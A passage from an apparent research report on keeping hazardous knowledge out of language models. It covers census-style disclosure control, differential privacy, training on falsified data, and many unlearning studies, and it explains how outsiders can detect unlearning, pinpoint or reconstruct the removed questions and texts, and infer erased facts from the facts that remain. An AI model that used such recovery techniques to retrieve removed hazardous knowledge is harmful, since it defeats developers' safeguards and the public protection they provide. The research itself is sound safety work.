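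The department says it aims to give the public accurate and objective information. A spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but didn't respond when NPR asked for examples. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand. That helps a town official who wants to know what a number means.

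The argument about accuracy is weaker, because rounding also introduces errors. Suppose 100 villages have 2 fishers each and the agency rounds to the nearest 5. The tables then show 0 fishers in every village and in the whole region, although the true total is 200. Noisy counts would usually add up to between 160 and 240. I chose numbers that make rounding look bad, and its errors would partly cancel if the villages differed more.

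Coarsening can also fail to protect people. Rounded to the nearest 5, a count of 3 becomes 5 and a count of 2 becomes 0, so Mara's neighbor would learn for certain that Mara fishes. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a protest by one of the pioneers of differential privacy that many other researchers signed, makes a similar point with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The agency publishes only combined figures. With invented numbers of employees, they might look like this:

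| | Brewery | Bottler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | – | – | 20 |
| South Bend | – | – | 12 |
| County | 19 | 13 | 32 |

North Bend's brewery could have anywhere from 7 to 19 employees. But the agency might also report that the county's publicly owned beer businesses, North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler, have 17 employees in total. Only one set of employee counts would then fit, with 12 at North Bend's brewery. Readers could work out the count for each of the four businesses, even though every reported figure combines two of them.

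Other critics worry more about lost data. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 district data, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. The last districting data without noise, from 1980, had much less detail on race and geography and no separate figures for people of voting age, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). Complementary suppression could add to the losses, and North Carolina's state budget office warns of "cascading data gaps" (NC OSBM, 2026).

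Critics also object to how the department made the decision. The order took effect immediately and without public comment, which the same Georgetown center criticized in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Dwork attributes the order to politics, citing a conservative group's complaint that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship from the census. The order doesn't mention citizenship, and Bureau officials deny that it had political aims.

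BEA's experience is some evidence against the most pessimistic predictions. The agency was about to adopt noise infusion when the order arrived, and it switched to grouping and rounding instead. BEA says this lets it publish more data, but doesn't specify whether that means more than before or more than noise infusion would have allowed.

### Where the order stands in December 2026

The order was still in force in early December, apparently unrevised, and no lawsuit against it seems to have been reported. The known lawsuits challenged the Bureau's earlier methods. In 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House official Stephen Miller, challenged the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census. The court ruled that the group had sued too late, and it refiled a case that now targets another statistical technique. A new administration could revoke the order before the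 2030 census.

The clearest effect so far has been delay. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it couldn't yet give a release date for the one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households, because it was assessing the order. More than 100 organizations asked the department to postpone the rule, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026). The press kit for the estimates, the Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), is dated October 29.

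Those estimates are a poor test of how the order will affect small places, because they cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a supplementary set, according to an October notice from the Census Bureau (2026). The five-year estimates cover much smaller areas, and on December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. Even these may not show the full effect, because the Bureau plans to change the survey's methods gradually until 2029.

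At a conference in August, Bureau officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data they had previously released, according to attendees' notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents, so even county figures may be hard to publish. Most of the Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release trial data in mid-2027 and ask for comments.

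### Why it doesn't hide general facts

Differential privacy protects individual records, but hazardous knowledge is usually a different kind of secret. In the standard example, a smoker takes part in a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads the study raises the smoker's premiums. The study has harmed the smoker but hasn't breached their privacy under this definition, because it would have reached the same conclusion without them. A differentially private version of the study should still find that smoking causes cancer, since noise that hid this finding would ruin the research.

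A developer removing hazardous knowledge has the opposite aim, because the dangerous part is normally a general fact, like the study's conclusion, and it doesn't matter which document the model learned it from.

Differential privacy would give little protection to a fact that appears in many documents, so a model could still learn it. Suppose a developer trains a model with an ε of 0.1, counting each document as one record. Adding or removing one document can then make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. For k documents the limit is e^(kε), so if 100 documents contain the same fact, removing all of them could change a probability by a factor of up to about 22,000.

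The method could help if the recipe for velmer appeared in only one letter among billions of documents, because the model would then be unlikely to reveal it. But the model would also fail to learn harmless facts that appear only once, and a developer who knew about the letter could leave it out of the training data.

A developer could instead try to protect the list of removed topics. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 topics were hazardous. Suppose the developer removes each hazardous topic with probability two-thirds and each harmless one with probability one-third. This satisfies the definition with an ε of 0.69, and finding a gap raises an outsider's confidence that a topic is hazardous from 1% to only 2%. But the model would keep three or four of the hazardous topics and lose about 330 harmless ones. To remove all 10 and still satisfy the definition, the developer would have to remove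 the other 990 as well.

### Teaching a model false information

Replacing true content with false or garbled content is different from adding noise, although the two can look similar. Census noise changes numbers by small, random amounts and preserves the overall patterns in the data. A developer who falsifies the recipe for velmer wants it to be wrong enough to be useless.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this as an addition to data filtering. They expected that a model trained on incorrect information would be harder to retrain on the real subject than one that simply lacked the information. They used a collection of biology documents as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous ones and had an AI model rewrite them in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text drastically and filled it with references to high-school biology. The researchers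 then mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of training.

The false documents seemed to slow later attempts to teach the model the subject, but only slightly, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding these documents worked better than filtering alone. Further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge test.

The models may not have learned dangerous facts from the false documents. The test was multiple choice, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess. They also note that a smaller trial at Anthropic had succeeded, so the failure may be due to how they produced the documents. The result is good evidence that the method is hard to use at scale, but weaker evidence that it can't work.

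Garbling answers with circuit breaking worked better in the same study. It made filtered models less likely to answer correctly even when the question came with the relevant passage, which filtering alone had not done. However, a scrambled answer is easier to notice than a plausible false one.

### How a falsehood gives itself away

A plausible falsehood has to agree with all of the model's other knowledge. Suppose a developer teaches a model that velmer is made from pears, when its main ingredient is honey. The model may still contain the facts that velmer makers buy from beekeepers and that the drink was once taxed as mead. The developer would have to change these facts too, much as a statistical office has to blank harmless cells in a table to protect a sensitive one. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote each document separately, and they think this is probably one reason their models didn't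 form coherent false beliefs.

Other sources are harder to control. If a cookbook and two other models all name honey and the falsified model gives a different answer, an outsider can notice the disagreement without knowing which answer is right. Comparison with other images exposed the fake farmland on Israel's official map in the same way. One disagreement is weak evidence, since models often make ordinary mistakes. But a model that is reliable about every other drink in the valley and confidently wrong about velmer might attract more attention than one with no information about it.

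A false answer can even narrow the possibilities. If outsiders know that every drink in the valley is based on honey, apples or pears, and that the developer falsifies sensitive answers, then the answer "pears" leaves only honey and apples. Census noise avoids this problem because the published number is sometimes the true one.

False answers could still waste the time of a malicious person who never checked them. They would be least effective against someone with access to good sources, who could find the truth there anyway.

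### The harm to honest users

Honest users are also unlikely to check every answer. Someone who is allergic to honey might ask what is in velmer, read that it contains pears, and drink it. If the model had refused to answer, they would have looked at the label.

Users of noisy census data know that the figures contain errors and can estimate how large the errors are. A developer who falsifies a model's answers can't give users similar guidance, because a warning on answers about velmer would reveal which answers were false. A general warning would protect the secret better but make the whole model less useful. If a developer announced that answers on 10 of 1,000 topics were deliberately false but didn't name the topics, users would have reason to doubt the answers on all 1,000.

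## Traces that unlearning leaves in language models

Unlearning changes a model that has already been trained, and the change can leave traces. Researchers have tested whether outsiders can tell whether a developer unlearned something, which facts it removed, and what the deleted text said. In some of these tests, the outsiders succeeded almost every time. But most of the tests used small models and facts about fictional or famous people, and the outsider usually started with a list of possible targets or a copy of the model from before the unlearning. No test revealed a hazard that the outsider had known nothing about.

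### Telling that unlearning happened

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues unlearned hazardous subjects from four open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion weights. They used RMU, the method that redirects a model's internal activity on unwanted text, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original. They then trained a small classifier on answers from each original model and its unlearned version, and tested whether it could identify which of the two wrote a new answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

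Unlearned models were easy to detect when asked about the removed subjects, because they often answered incoherently. The results on unrelated questions were more surprising. NPO made the models' writing worse in general, so for the smallest model the detector was right at least 99% of the time from text alone, whatever the question. RMU was harder to detect. An RMU version of the largest model, Yi-34B, correctly answered a question about algorithms for grouping data and gave a sensible explanation, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect unlearning.

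The RMU scores below are for text alone. They come from two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, titled *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)*.

| Model | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | Accuracy on chat requests |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 96% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 65% |
| Zephyr-7B | 54% | 50% |

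Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. In these figures, the trend depends mostly on the largest and smallest models, since unlearning was slightly harder to detect in the 14-billion-weight Qwen than in the 8-billion-weight Llama. On Zephyr, the detector did barely better than chance.

Access to a model's internal activity, which a chat window doesn't show, made detection much more reliable. When the detector used the numbers from which a model computes its output probabilities, its accuracy on unrelated questions was usually above 90%, and nearly 100% for Zephyr.

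Chen and colleagues trained the detectors on answers labeled as coming from the original or the unlearned version, and half of the training questions were about the removed subjects. When they used only questions about those subjects, the Llama detector still did well on the same subjects (95%) but was close to guessing on general knowledge (52%) and chat requests (55%). An outsider with an unfamiliar model wouldn't have labeled answers from it and would have to train a detector on other models. This worked fairly well between some models when the detector could use internal activity, but detectors trained on Llama transferred poorly.

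Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms. Suppose an outsider checks 100 models, of which 10 have unlearned something, and the detector classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will correctly flag 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90, so half of the flagged models have unlearned nothing. Checking many answers from each model wouldn't help if the detector kept making the same mistake about a model, as it might if a developer had retrained the model for a harmless purpose, such as writing shorter answers.

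The fact that a developer used unlearning also reveals very little, especially if the developer has announced it. Chen and colleagues worry that discovering it would encourage people to try to recover the missing knowledge, but to do that, people would need to know what was removed.

### Picking out the target

The same researchers took a first step toward finding the location. They tried to tell from the model's output whether a given question was about the unlearned data, and they were right more than 70% of the time.

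Deepak and colleagues studied this problem in much more detail. *FUMA*, another version of their study by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, describes the set-up. The researchers made 258 unlearned models from Llama 2 7B, most of which had unlearned a single question and its answer. The questions were about fictional authors from the TOFU benchmark or about real public figures. The outsider received five questions, knew that the developer had unlearned exactly one, and had to pick it out without knowing its answer.

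| What the outsider examined | How often the first choice was right |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 20% |
| The model's written answers | 23% |
| Its output probabilities | 23% |
| Its weights | 41% |
| Its weights, with those added during unlearning examined separately | 99% |

Someone using a chat window would have learned almost nothing about what was removed, because the unlearned models gave plausible answers to the removed questions. Someone with the weights could have learned much more. With 1,000 candidate questions instead of five, the best method was still right 98% of the time, while output probabilities were of no use.

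Mou and colleagues also gave the outsider only a rough list of topics, which were the names of public figures. For 27 of 30 models, the outsider's first choice among 2,878 possible questions was the unlearned one. This is the study's strongest evidence that traces can reveal what was removed. However, the outsider knew that the target was a single question about someone on the list. An outsider looking for a hazard would have no such list, and the unlearning might cover a whole subject.

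The 99% also depends on how the researchers did the unlearning. To save memory, they left the original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The best method examined the adapter separately. When the researchers examined only the original weights, they found the target 33% of the time, which is still better than guessing. A developer could merge the adapter into the original weights before releasing the model, and an outsider might then find the target much less often. The researchers expect their findings to extend to unlearning without an adapter but leave that for future work.

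More thorough unlearning made the targets easier to find. When the researchers unlearned 20 questions on a topic instead of one, the target's lead over the next most suspicious candidate grew about twentyfold. Unlearning for longer also increased the lead. The researchers could not reduce the unlearning much, because models still tended to give the original answer after fewer than 600 passes over the target. A developer who wants to be certain that a fact is gone may therefore leave a clearer trace of it in the model.

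Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, had much more success with text alone. The three unlearning methods they used made models refuse questions about the target, whereas the models of Mou and colleagues had mostly given plausible wrong answers. On three benchmarks, the outsider identified the targeted person or thing every time and reconstructed up to 95% of the removed questions. The usual measures of how well a model has unlearned its target didn't predict how easily the outsider would find it.

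This outsider had a large set of questions that the model still answered, but no access to the weights, the original model or the removed questions. That set included every target and the general forms of the questions. For velmer, the outsider would already have harmless questions about velmer and about other drinks, and would only need to find which combination the model refused. This search is a narrower version of the refusal discovery that recovered a model's forbidden topics. It wouldn't find a target whose name the outsider had never seen.

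The outsider recovered the questions without their answers, but a question can reveal most of the removed content as well as its topic. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that refuses to discuss one patient's psychiatric care. The refusal suggests that the patient received such care. Similarly, the question "How much honey goes into velmer?" reveals the main ingredient, unlike "What is in velmer?" Unlearning very specific questions may therefore reveal more than unlearning a whole subject.

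The models in this study also refused some questions close to the target, such as those linking the same person to somebody else. This made the exact target harder to identify, because several related facts looked equally likely to be the one removed.

### Damage around the target

Unlearning often damages knowledge that the developer meant to keep. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterward. The four methods it tested, including RMU and a version of NPO, had seemed to do little harm on standard tests.

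Some of the questions used keywords from the removed text. For example, if the removed text described mixing something dangerous, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. In one set of results, an AI judge gave the lowest possible score to the answers to 75% of these questions, usually because the answer was incomplete or gibberish. For questions on more distant subjects, the figure was 99%.

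The second number is higher only because the researchers trained another model to search for questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept the ones with the worst answers. So the 99% is evidence that a search can find holes far from the target, but not that they are common. The 75% is more informative, because the researchers wrote those questions without checking how the unlearned model would answer. Repairing the holes was also difficult. When Ko and colleagues retaught the models the lost knowledge, they had to balance this against the return of the harmful content, and new holes appeared elsewhere.

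Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from the removed text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 subjects, put together 100 sets of 50 passages, and unlearned each set separately, using two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and three unlearning methods. After each run, they measured the model's perplexity on the removed passages, on other passages about the same subject, and on passages about other subjects. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

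The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and the most destructive of the three methods. A perplexity ratio of 5 means roughly that the model gave each correct next token a fifth of the probability it had given before.

| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 5.0 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.5 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
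| Other subjects | 2.3 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

The order was the same on average for both models and all three methods, but the gentler methods did much less damage, raising perplexity by only 5% to 65% even on the removed passages.

This pattern suggests that an outsider might find an unknown target by looking for where the damage is worst. If a model gave strange answers about beekeeping, mead and the valley's other drinks, someone might suspect that its developer had removed something like velmer. However, no published study seems to have located an unknown target this way. Su and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with a known target and predicting, before any unlearning, which other passages would be damaged. For the most destructive method, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of damage reached 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match), but for NPO it was as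 low as 0.51.

Working backward from the damage would be much harder. The outsider would need the original model, or a good substitute, to know which answers had become worse. Quiz scores fell almost as much for other subjects (2.9 points) as for the same subject (3.6 points), so an outsider would probably need tens of thousands of questions to measure the difference reliably. Perplexity shows the difference more clearly, but measuring it requires output probabilities. Some subjects also showed more damage than others regardless of what the researchers had removed, so the most damaged subject may not be the one closest to the target.

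Damage can also make the exact target harder to identify. *PrivUn* (2026) describes "ripple effects", in which unlearning some private records also affects related ones. In a test on Enron emails, the researchers selected 5% of the data for unlearning. One kind of attack then recovered less than 1% of the selected data and less than 1% of related data they had not selected. If the target and related information have all disappeared, an outsider can't tell which part the developer wanted to remove. Deliberately removing harmless topics hides the target in the same way.

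### What a second version adds

An outsider can learn much more from two versions of a model than from one. Suppose five employees took 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 sick days, and their company publishes only the total, 28. Nobody could work out any one person's number from that total. Then the employee with 9 sick days asks the company to delete their record, and the total becomes 19. Anyone who saw both totals can subtract to get 9, even though the company deleted the record completely.

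Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, give formal definitions of what an outsider might do with two versions. As before, D is the training data and A the training procedure, and e is the deleted example. The outsider can query both

M = A(D) and M′ = A(D \ {e})

In deletion inference, the outsider also receives two examples, one of which is e, and must identify which one the developer deleted. In deletion reconstruction, the outsider must recover some or all of e without being given any examples. Reconstruction is harder, and an outsider who can do it can usually do deletion inference too, by checking which of the two examples resembles the reconstruction. Both definitions allow the outsider to know that something was deleted. Gao and colleagues compare this to a document with blacked-out lines, where readers can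 see that somebody removed text but not what it said.

Researchers have reconstructed whole sentences from very simple language models. A bigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the one before it, using counts of how often each pair occurs. If a developer deletes the sentence "velmer needs honey" and retrains the model, the counts for "velmer needs" and "needs honey" each fall by one and no others change. Modern language models don't store such counts, and deleting one sentence from their training data can slightly change billions of weights.

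Other simple models are just as exposed. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) studied linear regression, which predicts a number, such as someone's income, from a weighted sum of their characteristics. An outsider with one such model can barely tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data, but with the weights from before and after a deletion, plus some public data of the same kind, they could reconstruct the deleted record almost perfectly. The researchers retrained the model completely each time, so imperfect unlearning did not cause the leak.

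Some evidence suggests that comparison helps with more complex models too. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing the original and unlearned versions of a model identified the unlearned data better than standard tests on the original alone. Many of its experiments used an image classifier, but it reports that such attacks also work on language models. In the five-question test by Mou and colleagues, an outsider who compared output probabilities before and after unlearning found the target 49% of the time. An outsider who used the same measurement on the unlearned model alone found it 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

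The most direct test on language models is in *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025), later published at a conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. The "gold standard" is exact unlearning, which many researchers consider the safest method. Wu, Pang and colleagues trained two small models further on several collections of text, then repeated the training from the same base models without 10% of the texts. They tested whether an outsider could recover the second half of each removed text exactly, given the first half and the weights or output probabilities of both versions.

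The collections were MUSE (news articles and books), TOFU (fictional authors), and WMDP (hazardous subjects). The table shows how often the outsider recovered the second half word for word.

| Texts | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
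| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On TOFU with the smaller model, using the new version alongside the old one raised the success rate from 7% to 12%. This is good evidence that exact unlearning can make deleted text more vulnerable. The old version mixes the deleted text with everything else it learned, and comparing it with the new version helps separate the two.

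But the outsider already had half of every removed text, which is a great advantage. Wu and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of someone who knows a patient's name and date of birth and wants the rest of the medical record. The assumption is less realistic for hazardous knowledge, because anyone with the first half of a removed document already knows which subject the developer removed. The WMDP results therefore don't show that an outsider could discover an unknown hazard, even though the texts were about hazardous subjects.

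Most of the risk in these tests also came from the old version. The new version alone revealed almost nothing, and someone who still has the old version can ask it about the removed subject. The new version would mainly help a person seeking a hazard by showing which of the old model's many subjects the developer considered dangerous. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, because their outsider already knew which texts to look for.

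The two versions were also much more alike than a company's successive releases usually are, because they shared a base model and most of their further training. The old models had just been trained on the texts several times. A large model trained on a document only once, among trillions of tokens, might not be able to reproduce any of it.

### Exposing data that nobody deleted

Deleting one person's data can also expose somebody else's. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, explain this with the median. Suppose the same five employees have taken 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 sick days, and the company publishes the median, 5, instead of the total. If the employee with 9 days deletes their record, the new median is 4, because the company publishes the lower of the two middle numbers. The employee who left has now learned another person's number, which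 they could not have learned by staying.

The leak in this example might come only from using a median, which always reveals one person's number, so Cohen and colleagues proved a stronger result. They constructed a task that an organization can carry out once under differential privacy, which prevents outsiders from reconstructing the data. If the organization instead retrains perfectly after each deletion request, someone who controls a small number of records can delete them one by one and reconstruct almost all the others. The number of records needed must grow with the size of the data set, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly.

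Perfect retraining meets the formal standard for unlearning but still allows the attack. Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement, that someone who watches a series of deletions should learn nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. A published total meets this requirement, because when the employee with 9 sick days leaves, the new total reveals the 9 but nothing more about the other four people.

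The theorem is about a specially constructed task, and nobody has shown that language models have the same weakness. The attacker must also be able to choose what the organization deletes. This is realistic when people have a legal right to have their data erased, but developers decide for themselves which hazardous knowledge to remove.

The simpler problem with the median doesn't require an attacker, and something similar could in principle happen in a language model. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat a wrong recipe for velmer and one old letter gives the right one. A model trained on all of them will probably give the wrong recipe. If the developer removes the web pages but misses the letter, the retrained model might give the right recipe. But a single letter may be too little for the model to learn from.

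## Inferring removed facts from the facts that remain

A developer can erase a fact completely and still leave others that imply it. Suppose the developer removes the fact that Ann is Ben's mother but leaves the facts that Dora is Ben's sister and that Ann is Dora's mother. Anyone can ask the model for those two facts and work out the missing one, without access to the weights or an earlier version of the model.

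### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter standard for such cases. A method deeply unlearns a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains. Let K be everything the model knew, U the facts the method removed, and R a list of rules for deducing new facts from old ones. Ω(K \ U, R) then stands for the retained facts plus everything that follows from them, however many times someone applies the rules. The method deeply unlearns the target fact k if

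k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

Suppose the model knows five facts:

1. Ann is Ben's mother.
2. Dora is Ben's sister.
3. Ann is Dora's mother.
4. Carl is Ben's father.
5. Ann is Carl's wife.

The rules are that siblings have the same parents and that a father's wife is the mother of his children. If the developer erases only fact 1, facts 2 and 3 still imply it, and so do facts 4 and 5. To keep fact 1 from being inferred, the developer also has to erase one fact from each pair, which can be done in four ways.

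Each choice, together with fact 1, is a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing the whole set hides the target, but putting back any one of the facts would reveal the target again. Here, the developer has to remove two harmless facts to hide one. If the model also knew of another sister and her mother, the developer would have to break a third route to the target.

### An invented family

Wu and colleagues tested this on 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. They trained four models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights on these facts, then tried to make the models unlearn 55 family relationships, one at a time. Hiding one relationship could require removing more than 10 facts.

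The researchers scored four unlearning methods on how much of a minimal set each removed and how many of the other facts it kept. No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the target. On Llama 2 7B, it removed 75% of the minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts. When the researchers pushed it to remove at least 80% of the set to hide one relationship, the model kept only 77% of its other facts about these people.

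Even removing 80% of a minimal set may not be enough. Every fact in the set has to be removed, because the target can be inferred from a single remaining one unless the method has also damaged another fact needed for the same inference. Gradient ascent easily erased the target alone, with little loss of other facts, so a test of only the target can look reassuring.

The two larger models generally lost fewer unrelated facts. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so removing one fact also weakens the facts that imply it. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only four models, which differ in much more than size.

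### Clues that fall short of proof

Real facts rarely follow from each other as neatly as family relationships. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) took 200 facts that each of two models already stored, from a public database built largely on Wikipedia. After applying unlearning to each fact, they collected related facts that remained in the model and used another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly these supported the unlearned fact.

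By this measure, unlearning usually looked at least 20% less effective than when the researchers checked only the target. That figure can be misleading because many of the methods had barely worked to begin with, and even a small drop from a low score is a large percentage. In the 12 of 40 tests where unlearning scored above 0.5 out of 1 on the target alone, counting related facts reduced the score by 2% to 31%.

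In one case, a model became uncertain whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. It still contained the claims that the firm was known for its connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two claims, which was a sensible guess but not a deduction, since a property company can hire many architects.

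The judge also had an advantage because the researchers gave it the target and asked whether the clues supported that answer. An outsider who already suspected B+H could test that guess the same way. Someone who didn't know which firm or building to ask about would first have to find the right clues among the model's other knowledge.

### Cutting the supporting facts

A developer can try to find the chains of facts from which a removed fact could be inferred, and break them before releasing the model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method for this. It searches the model for these chains, discards those that don't really support the target fact, and picks a set of facts whose removal would break all the rest. It chooses the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence, which is called a minimum cut.

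The researchers tested it on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each model. For example, a model may forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but remember that Arthur is the father of both, which implies that they are siblings. The table averages the results of five unlearning methods. A route score of 1 means that every tested route contains a fact the model no longer gets right.

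| What the researchers unlearned | Qwen: route score | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma: route score | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.76 | 89% | 0.41 | 92% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 67% | 0.80 | 39% |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.92 | 79% | 0.63 | 90% |

The minimum cut did much less damage than removing every supporting fact. It broke the routes almost as well on Qwen but left many of them usable on Gemma. The 0.80 for Gemma overstates the success because two of the five methods ruined the model. After either one, Gemma gave none of its earlier answers about nearby facts and scored zero on a reasoning test, so nothing about Ron and Ginny could be inferred from its answers. The "nearby answers" exclude the supporting facts, so the table doesn't count the harmless knowledge that the researchers removed on purpose.

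The method worked less well as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average route score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues think the search may have missed more of the routes to the additional targets. Even with a tool that reads the model's internal activity, the search found only 1,376 valid routes on Gemma. A search of a map of facts compiled from the novels found 2,794. A developer who can't compile such a map wouldn't know how many routes the search had missed.

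It is unclear how well these findings apply to hazardous subjects. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a test published in August, compares earlier tests and finds that WMDP, which is widely used to test whether models have unlearned dangerous knowledge, has no questions that require combining several facts.

### The city that no document named

In the examples so far, someone collects the remaining facts and infers the removed one. A model might also do this during training, which would be a problem for data filtering. A developer could remove every document that states a fact and still leave hints about it scattered across thousands of others.

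The researcher Owain Evans calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning. The model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but the steps don't appear in the text it is reading or writing (Evans, 2026, *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*).

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this kind of inference with five cities hidden behind code names such as "City 50337". They trained GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short statements, each giving a hidden city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement gave a hidden city's real name, and they shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometers.

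When asked which city a code name stood for, the trained models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food in a five-option multiple-choice question, even though the wrong options came from neighboring countries. The random errors in the distances gave little protection because each city appeared in about 5,000 statements, and errors tend to cancel out over that many, as they do when an agency publishes the same count many times with new random errors each time.

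However, the 56% success rate comes from favorable cases, because the researchers deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They also had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

The experiment also differs from filtering in a more basic way, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to discover that the code name referred to it. A developer who filtered out Paris would remove everything written about the city, including its name and descriptions of its food. The model might still infer from the statements where City 50337 was, but it couldn't infer what people eat there.

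The code names also helped, because they showed the model which clues belonged together. In another task, the researchers trained models on the outputs of two simple functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", without naming either. The models were better than a baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly. Clues in ordinary documents aren't labeled, and Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about anything as complex as a real hazard.

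### Do stronger models infer more?

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometers, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. This suggests that the ability improves with scale, but the two models may also differ in design and training.

Later results are mixed. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots and then showed it examples of their answers. GPT-4o could name the chatbot that always answered in German but struggled with the other two, including one that used words beginning with vowels. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) found that, without writing out their reasoning, models including GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts they had just learned but could sometimes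 combine an invented fact with a familiar one.

Newer models are better at combining facts they already know well. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of these two-step questions right and 34% of the three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, but its successor, Opus 4.5, did worse. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), larger open-weight models were more likely to infer a task's hidden structure, though models overall did so less often than people.

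Most of these tests prevent the model from writing out its reasoning, so they probably understate what an outsider could infer from the same facts. An outsider could let the model reason at length, or collect the facts and give them to a more capable model.

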